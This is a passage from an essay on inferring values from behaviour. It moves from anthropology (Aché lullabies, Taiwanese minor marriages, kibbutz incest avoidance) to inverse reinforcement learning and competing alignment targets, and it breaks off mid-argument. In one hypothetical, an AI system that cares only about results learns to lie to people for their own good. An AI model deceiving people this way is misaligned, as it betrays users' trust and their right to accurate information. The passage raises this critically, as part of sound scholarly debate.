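Singh and Hill think the Northern Aché lost dance and lullabies when their population shrank drastically, along with shamanism, farming and the ability to make fire. They kept fire by carrying burning sticks. The dances and lullabies may instead have disappeared when the Northern Aché were settled on reservations in the twentieth century, as their puberty ceremonies and hunting magic did.

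The timing of the losses matters a great deal. If they followed the earlier collapse, many generations of parents failed to reinvent the lullaby in the kind of isolation Fox had in mind. If they happened on the reservations, the songs had been gone for only a few decades when Hill finished his fieldwork, less than the few generations Fox allowed.

On either timing, Northern Aché babies still cried after the songs were lost, so the problem that lullabies solve remained. Their parents tickled them, pulled funny faces and talked to them playfully. Hill says that the Aché cared most about their families and friends, much like people anywhere. Concern for children therefore survived the loss of the songs, which is hard to explain if songs and ceremonies created that concern, as a strong origin view holds. But the concern did not bring the songs back, though a strong expression view predicts that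 it would.

Singh used to treat dance and lullabies as universal. He now thinks that people must invent and learn them, as they do with fire-making, although humans may still have evolved to respond to them. The Northern Aché went to such trouble to keep fires burning that they obviously wanted fire, but they did not rediscover how to make it.

### The incest taboo

Nearly every society forbids sex between close relatives, and scholars have long argued about whether this rule expresses a drive or restrains one. James Frazer argued in 1910 that the law forbids only what people are inclined to do. He reasoned that nobody needs a law against putting a hand in the fire, so a law against incest must hold back a natural desire for it. Sigmund Freud agreed, and wrote that "an incestuous love-choice is in fact the first and regular one". In his theory, people's disgust at incest conceals a repressed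 desire for it.

Edvard Westermarck had argued the opposite in 1891. He claimed that people who live closely together from early childhood feel little sexual interest in each other. He thought natural selection had produced this reaction because the children of close relatives are more often unhealthy. He also claimed that people turned their own aversion into moral disapproval and then into law.

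The existence of the incest taboo can't settle the matter, since both sides use it as evidence. A better test needs unrelated people who grew up together and whose families allow them to marry or even insist on it.

Two forms of marriage in northern Taiwan created a natural experiment close to this one. In a "major" marriage, the couple usually met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, the husband's parents adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her with their son as his future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf summarises more than 40 years of work on these marriages in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*. He relied mainly on household registers that the Japanese colonial government kept from 1905.

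Wolf reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages. Women whose husbands' families had adopted them at an early age had 40 per cent fewer children than women in major marriages, and were three times as likely to divorce. He also asked relatives and neighbours about 551 women. By their accounts, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have affairs as women who had married a stranger.

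He then compared minor marriages with one another, using women born between 1890 and 1920. In the last column of the table, he subtracts five births for every divorce, his rough estimate of how many children each divorced woman would otherwise have had.

| Wife's age at adoption | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | After subtracting for divorces |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 2 | 210 | 159 |
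| 4 | 238 | 176 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
| 8 | 242 | 222 |
| 10 | 265 | 220 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

The earlier a couple met, the fewer children they had. Wolf had already concluded in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction* (1970), contrary to Frazer, that the incest taboo "does not prohibit what men's feelings incline them to do".

Shor and Simchai review other causes that critics have proposed. Adoption may have traumatised the girls, or the parents may have favoured their son and made the girl resent him. Minor marriages also had less ceremony and lower status. Status cannot easily explain the table, because every marriage in it was a minor one, but harm from adoption could explain it if girls adopted younger suffered more.

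About 5 per cent of the brides in minor marriages arrived before their future husbands were born, so the boy was the baby when the couple met. These marriages produced 193 births per 1,000 years, close to the 180 for couples in which the girl had been the baby and the boy a small child. If the girl's early adoption had lowered fertility, births should have risen with her age at adoption in this group too. They did not, although the group is small and its figures are erratic. Wolf concluded that what matters is the age of the *younger* partner when the couple meet.

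Shor and Simchai also object, fairly, that births and divorces are poor measures of desire, especially where families press couples hard to have sons. They add that couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average, which fits reduced attraction better than aversion. The anthropologist Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village, where some men married a father's brother's daughter they had grown up with. These couples had 23 per cent fewer children than other couples and divorced four times as often. However, because the spouses were cousins, inbreeding may account for some of the difference in births.

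Kibbutz children's houses offered a second test, because the children in them were mostly unrelated and nobody arranged their marriages. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up in kibbutzim. In the summary of his 1971 article, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, he reported no marriages within a peer group and called the avoidance completely voluntary. Shor and Simchai explain that 14 couples had in fact come from the same group, but none had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher had calculated that about 4 per cent of marriages should fall within small groups by chance, which would be about 110.

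Marriage is an imperfect measure of attraction here, since most of these young people left for the army and met many others before they married, so Shor and Simchai asked people about attraction directly. In 2006 they interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had each lived with the same peers from birth until at least age six.

| Strongest feeling towards any of these peers | Share of the 60 |
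|---|---|
| Strong attraction | 33% |
| Moderate attraction | 20% |
| Indifference | 43% |
| Aversion | 3% (two women) |

Only three of the 60 reported consensual intercourse with a peer. Half said they had not wanted to harm the group, and about a third mentioned negative messages about such relationships. One woman who dated a classmate when she was in her twenties recalled people from the kibbutz asking her whether it was incest. Shor and Simchai conclude that loyalty to a close-knit group discouraged the relationships and, to some extent, the attraction.

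These interviews are strong evidence against the claim that growing up together produces disgust, but weaker evidence against the claim that it weakens desire. Interviewees counted as attracted even if they were drawn to only one peer out of six or seven and indifferent to the rest, and there was no comparison group of ordinary classmates. Some of those who reported attraction said it was weaker than what they felt for outsiders. The researchers also found interviewees through personal contacts, and some were recalling feelings from 50 years earlier. Other sociologists have defended Westermarck, and Shor and Simchai (2012) replied in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*.

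The interviews also weaken Shepher's case because, if kibbutz members frowned on relationships between peers, the young people grew up with a taboo, and the lack of marriages may reflect that rule as well as a feeling. A Freudian could similarly argue that children in Taiwan who were raised as brother and sister may have absorbed the ordinary taboo on sibling incest before their parents told them to marry. The institution would then have caused their reluctance, as the origin view holds. The table can't rule this out, because the girls who arrived earliest also spent the longest time in the role of a sister.

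Still, Freud's theory fits the facts worst. Taiwanese parents demanded these marriages, yet the couples seem to have been less attracted to each other than couples who met as strangers. On the best reading of the evidence, growing up together usually reduces attraction, by an amount that varies from person to person.

### From a feeling to a rule

Westermarck's second claim needs its own evidence, because people do not usually outlaw whatever they personally dislike. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2003) found that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex judged incest between other brothers and sisters more harshly. This makes it plausible that private aversion contributes to public disapproval. But the people they studied had already grown up with the taboo, so the result can't show how the taboo began.

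Aversion from a shared childhood also explains only part of what the taboo forbids. A father and daughter did not grow up together, and in Wolf's data the effect was weaker when the husband was at least eight years older than the wife. The medieval Church's ban on marrying sixth cousins applied to people who might never have met. Other theorists have explained such rules as ways to prevent rivalry within the family or to make families seek allies through marriage. Wolf came to treat avoidance and taboo as separate problems in *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*.

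Frazer's argument also assumes that the people who make a rule are the people it restrains, which is often false. Most people may find an act repellent and forbid it because a few are tempted. Elders can forbid what only the young want to do, and a ruler can forbid what nobody else objects to.

We can learn very little about what people want from a prohibition alone. The early Christian fast restrained a desire everyone had, since going without food means little to someone who is never hungry. A ban on eating the dead may mostly express horror. Yet a written code could phrase both rules the same way and attach the same penalty.

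Observers can learn more when a rule is absent, unenforced or reversed. Kelly's driver speeds up where there are no police, so the limit was holding back a wish to go faster. In Taiwan, parents reversed the usual rule and their children were still reluctant. Where a rule is still in place, the effort needed to enforce it is a weaker clue. If people must watch one another constantly to prevent an act, they are probably tempted by it, but a rule that needs little policing may mean either that people dislike the act or that they have learned to resist it.

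## Learning values from observed practice

Engineers have tried to build software that infers what people care about from how they behave, much as an anthropologist does in the field. The best-known method, inverse reinforcement learning, could in principle learn values that nobody has managed to write down. But people who live under an institution often behave alike for different reasons, and the method has trouble telling those reasons apart.

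### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each situation or action a score, and a program searches for the way of acting that earns the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards:

1. The programmer describes the setting, including what a person can do there and what each action leads to.
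2. The program records what the person does.
3. The programmer assumes some link between wants and actions, for example that the person always chooses the best option.
4. The program searches for a reward function that would make the recorded actions sensible.
5. It then uses that reward function to choose actions in new settings.

The last step gives this method its advantage over imitation. A program that only copies a cook's movements fails in a different kitchen, but one that infers the cook wants soup can look for the stove.

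Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour because no action is worse than another. Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, though this may not be the reward function that actually guides the behaviour.

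Later methods often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. How often someone picks an option then indicates how strongly they prefer it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out how much ambiguity remains under such an assumption and showed that watching people in several environments can reduce it.

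However, this progress depends on the assumption being right, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had already shown in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can fit them when combined with a suitable planner. For example, a woman who fasts every Friday may value fasting and act sensibly on that value. But she may also want nothing and fast mechanically, or hate fasting and always do what she likes least.

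Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler theories doesn't rule out the last two explanations, though most people would dismiss them as far-fetched. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses what she wants and how she acts on it. Saying that she fasts mechanically is simpler than giving a realistic account of her wants and biases. Watching her in more settings may not help either, since a suitable planner can explain those actions too.

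An observer therefore needs some assumptions that cannot come from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Research on drives can also suggest some. For example, an observer who assumes that hunger is unpleasant for everyone will interpret the Friday fast as a sacrifice rather than a treat.

More recently, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined three standard assumptions about how people choose: that they always choose the best option, and two versions of noisy choice. For each, they worked out which reward functions fit the observed behaviour and how far real behaviour can depart from the assumption before the conclusions go wrong. They think nobody will ever fully remove the ambiguity about rewards or the mismatch between assumed and real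 behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

A man may sincerely want to keep the fast but give in whenever he smells bread. A program that assumes his lapses are random will conclude that he values bread more than fasting. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 confirmed that wrong assumptions about how people err can cause large errors in the values a program infers, and that more realistic assumptions reduce those errors. Other researchers tried to learn people's biases from data but ran into serious practical difficulties.

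### Three reasons for sharing food

Institutions make it even harder to infer people's values from their behavior, because a successful institution gets people with different motives to act alike. In the honesty model, communities with very different levels of guilt could behave identically while the fine was in force. Similarly, when an act is prohibited, it is hard to tell whether anyone is tempted to do it.

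Suppose people in a village share their food. A program compares three explanations: they value fairness, they fear a sanction, or they respect the custom. It starts by giving each a probability of one third. After each observation of sharing, it multiplies each probability by how likely sharing would be if that explanation were true, then rescales them to add up to 1.

| What the program sees | Chance of sharing under each explanation (fairness, fear, custom) | Fairness | Fear | Custom |
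|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| People share under the standing rules | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The sanction lapses and they still share | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| The custom changes to keeping one's food and they still share | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour under the standing rules, so the program could observe a thousand meals and learn nothing about motives. To distinguish the explanations, it needs to observe behaviour when institutions change. It learns more from a single observation after the sanction lapses. If people had stopped sharing at that point, the probability that fear was the motive would have risen to 0.73.

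But the chances in the second column are assumptions. The villagers may not have heard that the sanction has lapsed, in which case frightened people would still share with probability 0.8. The probabilities after the lapse would then be 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and the program would have learned almost nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone cannot show which set of numbers is right. Asking the villagers what they have heard would help, but the program would then need assumptions about whether they answer honestly.

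The example also treats the motives as exclusive, whereas *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that people probably follow most norms for a mixture of reasons. It suggests measuring how far someone has made a norm their own by how little their compliance depends on outside reward. The noisy-choice assumption offers a way to do this. In its simplest form, the natural logarithm of the odds of sharing equals the total strength of the motives for sharing. If people share 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the logarithm is 2.20. Writing *f* for fairness, *s* for fear of the sanction and *c* for respect for custom,

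*f* + *s* + *c* = 2.20.

One equation cannot determine three unknowns, however precisely the program measures the 90 per cent. If sharing falls to 80 per cent when the sanction lapses, the logarithm of the new odds gives *f* + *c* = 1.39. If the custom then reverses, so that respect for it pulls people towards keeping their food, and sharing falls to 60 per cent, *f* − *c* = 0.41. Solving the three equations gives 0.90 for fairness, 0.81 for fear and 0.49 for custom.

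This calculation works only if motives stay the same when the institution changes, and sometimes they may not. If a sanction weakens people's sense of fairness, as the threat of punishment by an onlooker may have done in the economic games, *f* will be different after the sanction ends, and the equations can't be combined.

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) used a similar method to vary people's reasons for obeying. Online participants moved a circle across a screen past a traffic light. The rule was to wait for the red light to turn green, but waiting cost them about half their earnings. About 500 people played each of four versions, and each version after the first added something to the previous one.

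| Version | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule alone, with nobody else affected | 55% |
| Breaking it cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| Breaking it also brings a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| The chance of losing all earnings rises to 90% | 78% |

An observer who saw only the last version might attribute all the obedience to the threat, although most people obeyed without one. The researchers also asked separate groups what they would do at various levels of disapproval or obedience among other people. With the rule alone, about 27 per cent followed it at every level. Gächter and colleagues take this as a rough measure of respect for rules for their own sake. They found similar obedience in a version without traffic lights, so people were not just carrying over a driving habit. Still, all the participants had grown up with parents, schools and police, any of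 which might have taught them to respect rules.

The same limit applies to the village. The program's figure of 0.88 for fairness is evidence about what these villagers value, but not about whether an institution taught them to value it.

Some programs learn a community's rules without learning the motives behind them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes simulated agents that infer a community's norms from its collective behaviour. The agents can sustain these norms as members come and go, and can develop shared norms when there were none at the start. The experiments do not show why anyone complies. A machine that learned this way could fit into a community while its rules were enforced, but it would have no basis for predicting what people would do if enforcement stopped.

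### Learning generosity from a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to teach programs the generosity of two groups of people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a one-minute game in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The player's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook, whom a computer secretly controlled, had a long walk. The player could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time to make soup.

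In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The researchers trained a separate program on each group's play. Both programs learned a reward function in which having onions in one's own pot was worth 1. The value of the other cook having an onion was 0.27 in the program trained on Latino players and 0.08 in the one trained on White players.

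The difference persisted in six new kitchen layouts. The researchers then gave the programs an unrelated task, in which an agent with a good income could donate money to a poorer one. The program trained on Latino players donated more often. The researchers made this transfer possible by replacing "onion" with "resource" in the reward function, so the programs did not infer on their own that the two situations were alike.

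The experiment shows that the method can recover a difference in average behaviour and apply it elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence that the programs learned two cultures' values. The published figures imply that group membership accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing, which means that many White players were more generous than many Latino players. Oliveira and colleagues mention gender and political leaning as other influences on behaviour, and 78 per cent of the White players were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino players. The apparent cultural difference may therefore partly reflect the make-up of the samples. The researchers also didn't test whether the two groups differ in how much they donate, and if the groups don't differ, the programs generalised a value that the players did not hold.

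Players' generosity also changed during the experiment. In the second round they worked in the less convenient kitchen, and a randomly chosen half had a partner who passed them onions. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The researchers trained their programs on the first round. If they had used the third, they would probably have inferred greater generosity from the players who had just been helped, even though a minute of help is unlikely to have given anyone a lasting new standard.

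### Rules that seem pointless

A program that infers the purpose of people's actions may discard details that seem to have none. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this risk with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and keep finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A program might reasonably infer that the men want arrows that fly straight, and leave out the smoke and the dark feathers.

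The Awá have norms about the feathers and length of their arrows. Bright feathers are for the religious ornaments that women make. The one man who uses them on his arrows, which are also much longer than usual, does not socialise with the rest of the village, and people mock him. Children copy even the useless steps when they learn to open a puzzle box, so they would probably learn Awá arrow-making better than a program that keeps only what works.

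Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if breaking it has no direct material effect on anyone else, though they stress that such rules can mean a great deal to those who follow them. They used a simulation to study why groups have so many silly rules. Simulated members benefit from staying in a group only if more than half of them will punish people who break important rules. Members don't know the true share of punishers, but each time a rule comes into play, they see whether a bystander is willing to enforce it. Silly rules give them many more chances to estimate that share, at little risk.

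The researchers simulated groups of 100 members in which 60 per cent were punishers, then made everyone much less certain of that figure. When enforcement was only a small burden and 90 per cent of interactions involved silly rules, about three quarters of the groups survived to the end, with an average of 50 members. Where silly rules were rarer, the surviving groups lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which was better for the members because they no longer benefited from staying. But if members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules only made them worse off.

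Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), found another possible benefit. Their simulated agents learned by trial and error to gather berries. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, so the agents had trouble working out which berry caused the harm. In one version, eating the poisonous berry left a mark that only other agents could see, and agents earned points for punishing anyone who was marked. This taboo helped the agents learn to avoid the poison. They did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the extra rule gave them more practice at punishing, and better enforcement made it easier to learn what to avoid.

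These simulations may help explain why institutions have so many rules that no drive accounts for, such as fasting on Wednesday rather than Tuesday. They do not explain why people come to care about such rules. The researchers built in the reward for punishing marked agents, and an agent that avoids the harmless berry is only avoiding a penalty, so it has acquired no value by Bowles's test.

A program that learns by observing people would find that everyone avoids both kinds of berry and punishes anyone who eats either. This behaviour doesn't show which taboo protects people's health. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a program that treats all enforced rules alike may make two mistakes. It may predict that a dress code will be as widespread as a rule against dangerous driving. And when people cannot keep every rule, it may drop safety rules as readily as rules about feathers. To avoid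 these mistakes, the program needs data on what happens when people break a rule, as well as on how often they keep it.

### What text records

Large language models learn mainly from text. Institutions produce much of the writing about values, including laws, sermons, textbooks and company policies. These texts are better evidence of what people were supposed to do than of what they did or why. The Didache, for example, does not record how many believers kept its weekly fasts, or whether they kept them when away from home.

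Text has an advantage over watching a single village, however, because some histories, diaries, novels and arguments about rules describe what people did after a law lapsed or a church closed. A model trained on them can learn from changes in institutions, which the food-sharing program had no data on. But people write about such changes selectively, and a model may learn the official version of events simply because it appears more often.

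Unequal coverage also affects whose values a model learns. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) note that language models often reflect the values of specific groups by default. To correct this, they had models role-play social situations adapted to different cultures, then trained models on the conversations. This brought the models' answers closer to the answers people in each culture gave in the World Values Survey. The improvement is useful, but surveys record what people say they value, and the conversations came from models that had already learned about these cultures from text.

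Old texts can also preserve norms that people have abandoned. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a proposal to teach machines norms from children's stories, and notes that even stories ten or twenty years old may contain ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion. A robot that cannot discard such norms may help them persist, much as parents do in Bisin and Verdier's model.

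Developers can also write down the standards they want a model to follow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a method called constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles that people can inspect and change. The paper suggests that a model trained to use judgement should in principle cope better with changing norms than one trained to follow fixed rules. But a model that learned its judgement from the same texts may have absorbed the same outdated assumptions.

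A model can know a lot about a norm without being disposed to follow it, just as Kelly's scholar can know the norms of ancient Sparta without living by them. This makes it hard to study how models learn norms, because a model that behaves politely may only be repeating what it absorbed in training. *Reading the Room* (2026) therefore uses 48 arbitrary norms that are unlikely to appear in training data, such as using invented words or writing more than 400 words. The model has to infer each norm from how a simulated community behaves.

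This design separates new learning from old knowledge, but a model that follows such a norm may still be responding only to the community's approval. Researchers could test this by moving the model to a community that doesn't enforce the norm and checking whether the model still follows it. Even if it kept writing 400 words, it might just have formed a habit, and deciding whether the habit counts as a value would again require assumptions about how the model's wants, if it has any, lead to its actions.

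## Which values to specify: drives, institutions or considered ideals

Even if a program could work out why each villager shares food, its designers would still have to choose which of those reasons an AI system should act on. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value, often do not make this choice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant. The figure for preferences is partly due to the sample, because the researchers looked for papers that cited four influential works, most of them about training models on people's preferences. The sample is less likely to explain why so few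 papers specify whose values they mean.

Writers who do choose usually favour people's drives, the norms of their institutions, or the ideals they would hold after reflection. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her keep her church's Friday fast, then tells it at noon that Friday to order lunch. An assistant built around drives would weigh her hunger against her wish to belong. One built around norms would consider what her church expects, and one built around ideals would try to work out what she would want if she thought it over.

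### Drives

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed starting from what humans share with other mammals. They drew on affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion. Jaak Panksepp, who named the field, described seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, grief and play. An AI system could begin with a similar picture of human motives and refine it by watching people. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) suggests that such a system might need fewer examples. The best argument for the proposal is that it supplies some of the assumptions a program needs before it can learn values from behaviour.

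The proposal is more modest than its title suggests. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* and a later follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. Drives are only the first of these. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* acknowledges major controversies in the underlying sciences. Researchers still disagree about whether monkeys resent unequal rewards, so they probably won't agree on a list of mammalian values soon.

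A bolder version would define human values as whatever preferences natural selection has given people, and leave advanced AI systems to work out the details. This would turn a philosophical question into a scientific one. It also seems to explain how preferences can be mistaken. For example, people crave sugar because it was scarce for their ancestors, and the craving now harms them.

But calling the craving a mistake requires a standard, and reproductive success is a poor one. Contraception defeats the evolutionary purpose of sexual desire, yet few people think that everyone who uses it is confused about what they value. If defenders say the craving is a mistake because people would reject it on reflection, they are appealing to considered ideals rather than drives. They would also need to appeal to reflection to exclude drives that nobody wants an AI to promote, such as the rivalry that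 may lead children to give up a treat to stop a partner from getting more.

Smart and colleagues object to treating values as universal things that people possess, and argue that people construct them in particular social and cultural contexts. They go too far if they mean that no values are shared, since people at field sites from Vanuatu to Siberia named generosity and theft without prompting. Their criticism is much stronger when applied to people's priorities and the particular content of their values. A specification for an AI system that covered only shared values might include the loyalty that villagers in Yasawa care about, but it would omit their expectation that a good person goes to church.

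### Institutions and norms

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who co-wrote the study of silly rules, thinks designers are mistaken when they try to extract values from individuals. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that shared judgements about what is acceptable shape what individuals value. People reach these judgements through institutions, which for her include both courts and conversations about a colleague who left the milk out. She sees norms as the equilibria of these processes, so a list of norms soon goes out of date.

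Hadfield would instead give AI systems "normative competence", the ability to work out what an unfamiliar community accepts and punishes. Her example is a request for pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A model that has learned a general rule against drawing only white men may get this badly wrong. A human designer would know better, or would ask whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* cast actors of colour as America's founders. Hadfield's group is testing whether AI agents fit in better if they attend to what others punish and to the authorities that others consult before punishing.

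For the same reason, she doubts that developers can align a model just by giving it a written constitution. A phrase like "due process" guides people only because courts have rules about evidence, who may speak, and how to settle disagreements among judges.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They point out that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and that a comedy-writing assistant should not behave like a customer-service agent. If appropriate behavior depends this much on the setting, no single set of values will suit every use of AI. An approach based on norms can allow for these differences and be updated as the norms change.

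The main weakness of Hadfield's account is that an AI system could learn a community's norms perfectly and then help to enforce an unjust one. A newcomer to Mississippi in 1850 with excellent normative competence would have learned to hand over people who had escaped from slavery. Learning from punishment makes this worse, because the most visible norms are those of people with the power to punish. Hadfield uses "normative" only for a system that classifies actions as acceptable or unacceptable, so her account explains how to predict a community's verdicts but not why anyone should accept them.

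Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. In their example of how institutions distort values, someone joins a social network for meaningful connection, but the platform measures this as daily active users, and its investors see only quarterly revenue. An AI system could therefore serve the platform perfectly without giving the user what they came for.

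They trace part of the problem to economists and engineers representing what people want as a ranking of options. A ranking doesn't show people's motives, as behaviour often doesn't, and it leaves out their reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, they appear to have different tastes and nothing to argue about. A ranking also leaves out the shared meaning of a practice such as bowing, which people understand as a way of showing respect.

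Edelman and colleagues think written principles do little better. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. They instead propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold.

Their main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A chatbot interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation had become wiser, and the researchers combined these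 judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject. But people can think a procedure is fair without thinking its result is right, and a chatbot that urges people to look past slogans may be teaching them its designers' way of talking about values. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". In answering the question about wisdom, people also say which values they ought to move towards, which takes the method beyond existing norms.

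### Considered ideals

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who helped found the field of AI alignment, proposed the best-known target of this kind, *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and had grown closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree. The best argument for this is that people have repeatedly come to see their earlier values as mistakes, and an AI that served only their present values would preserve any mistakes in them.

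Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation or check the result, and the wishes may never converge. Yudkowsky himself doubts that knowledge would bring complete agreement. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares note that legislators with very different politics could agree to act on leaded petrol once it was clear that it damaged children's brains. But Yudkowsky and Soares guess that facts can settle only some disagreements, within some cultures. They add that designers need not resolve all of moral philosophy to avoid the worst outcome, because a large majority of people would rather life on Earth did not end.

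The extrapolation would also have to start from people whom institutions have already shaped. If two villages have different ideas of honour, reflection might refine each idea without bringing the two closer.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a target that is easier to check. In *Position*, they argue that developers should align AI with people's aspirations rather than their aggregated preferences. They set a floor that no local preference can override. The AI's objective is competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, and it must pursue this accurately, honestly and lawfully. Above the floor, the AI adapts to local manners and to genuine trade-offs, such as the one between independence and duty to family.

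Their case rests on a version of the two-way view, in which values and institutions form a joint equilibrium. Where jobs go to people with connections, people who trust strangers lose out, so people learn to favour their own circle. If they also come to think favouritism is right, reform becomes harder. An entrepreneur who relies on strangers' trust fails, and her neighbours take this as proof that the system is rigged. An AI system trained on local preferences would help people find contacts and justify using them, and so strengthen the values that keep the institution going.

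Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon told the World Values Survey that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, which seems to reflect a value. Kazeev and Phan also report that about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections is common. This is weaker evidence of values, because it is a belief about how things work, and people who hold it may detest the practice.

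Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, the floor would hold even against humanity's idealised wishes. People often do better when overconfident, so an AI system that cared only about results might learn to lie to them for their own good. If idealised humanity approved of such lies, an AI that followed its wishes would lie, but Kazeev and Phan would still forbid it. They defend the floor as a set of means that help with almost any goal.

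However, "almost any goal" includes many bad ones, and a police state also benefits from accurate records and predictable rules. The floor may not even exclude the practices Kazeev and Phan use to argue for it. They note that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and that it remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An honest AI would have to tell a parent about the harm physical punishment does. But if the parent still put obedience first, it is unclear which part of the floor would forbid the AI to help. Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off, so they need another value to rule out this parent's choice.

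### Whether origin settles authority

Each target can look suspect once we know its origin. Natural selection favoured drives that led to more descendants, powerful people often set norms, and considered ideals usually owe something to a particular education. Kazeev and Phan face the objection that their floor consists of Western, post-Enlightenment values. They admit that their defence belongs to a tradition, but reply that an accurate statement must match reality, whichever culture first valued accuracy.

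The objection may commit the *genetic fallacy*, which is to judge a claim true or false merely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for or against the ring, but chemists could test the idea. Similarly, the fact that your church taught you to care about strangers does not show that strangers don't matter, and the fact that evolution made you love your children does not show that you ought to love them.

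How a person came to hold a belief can still be a reason to doubt it if they have no other grounds for it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who discovers they have taken it should stop being confident that Napoleon lost until they have looked for evidence, though they should not conclude that he won. It is much less clear where to look for evidence about value.

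In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street developed this worry into an argument against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, including their own survival, their children and the return of favours.
2. Realists must say whether this influence had anything to do with independent truths about value.
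3. If it had nothing to do with them, people's values could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If there was a connection, the obvious one is that ancestors who grasped the truths left more descendants. But there is a simpler explanation. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not such care is independently good.
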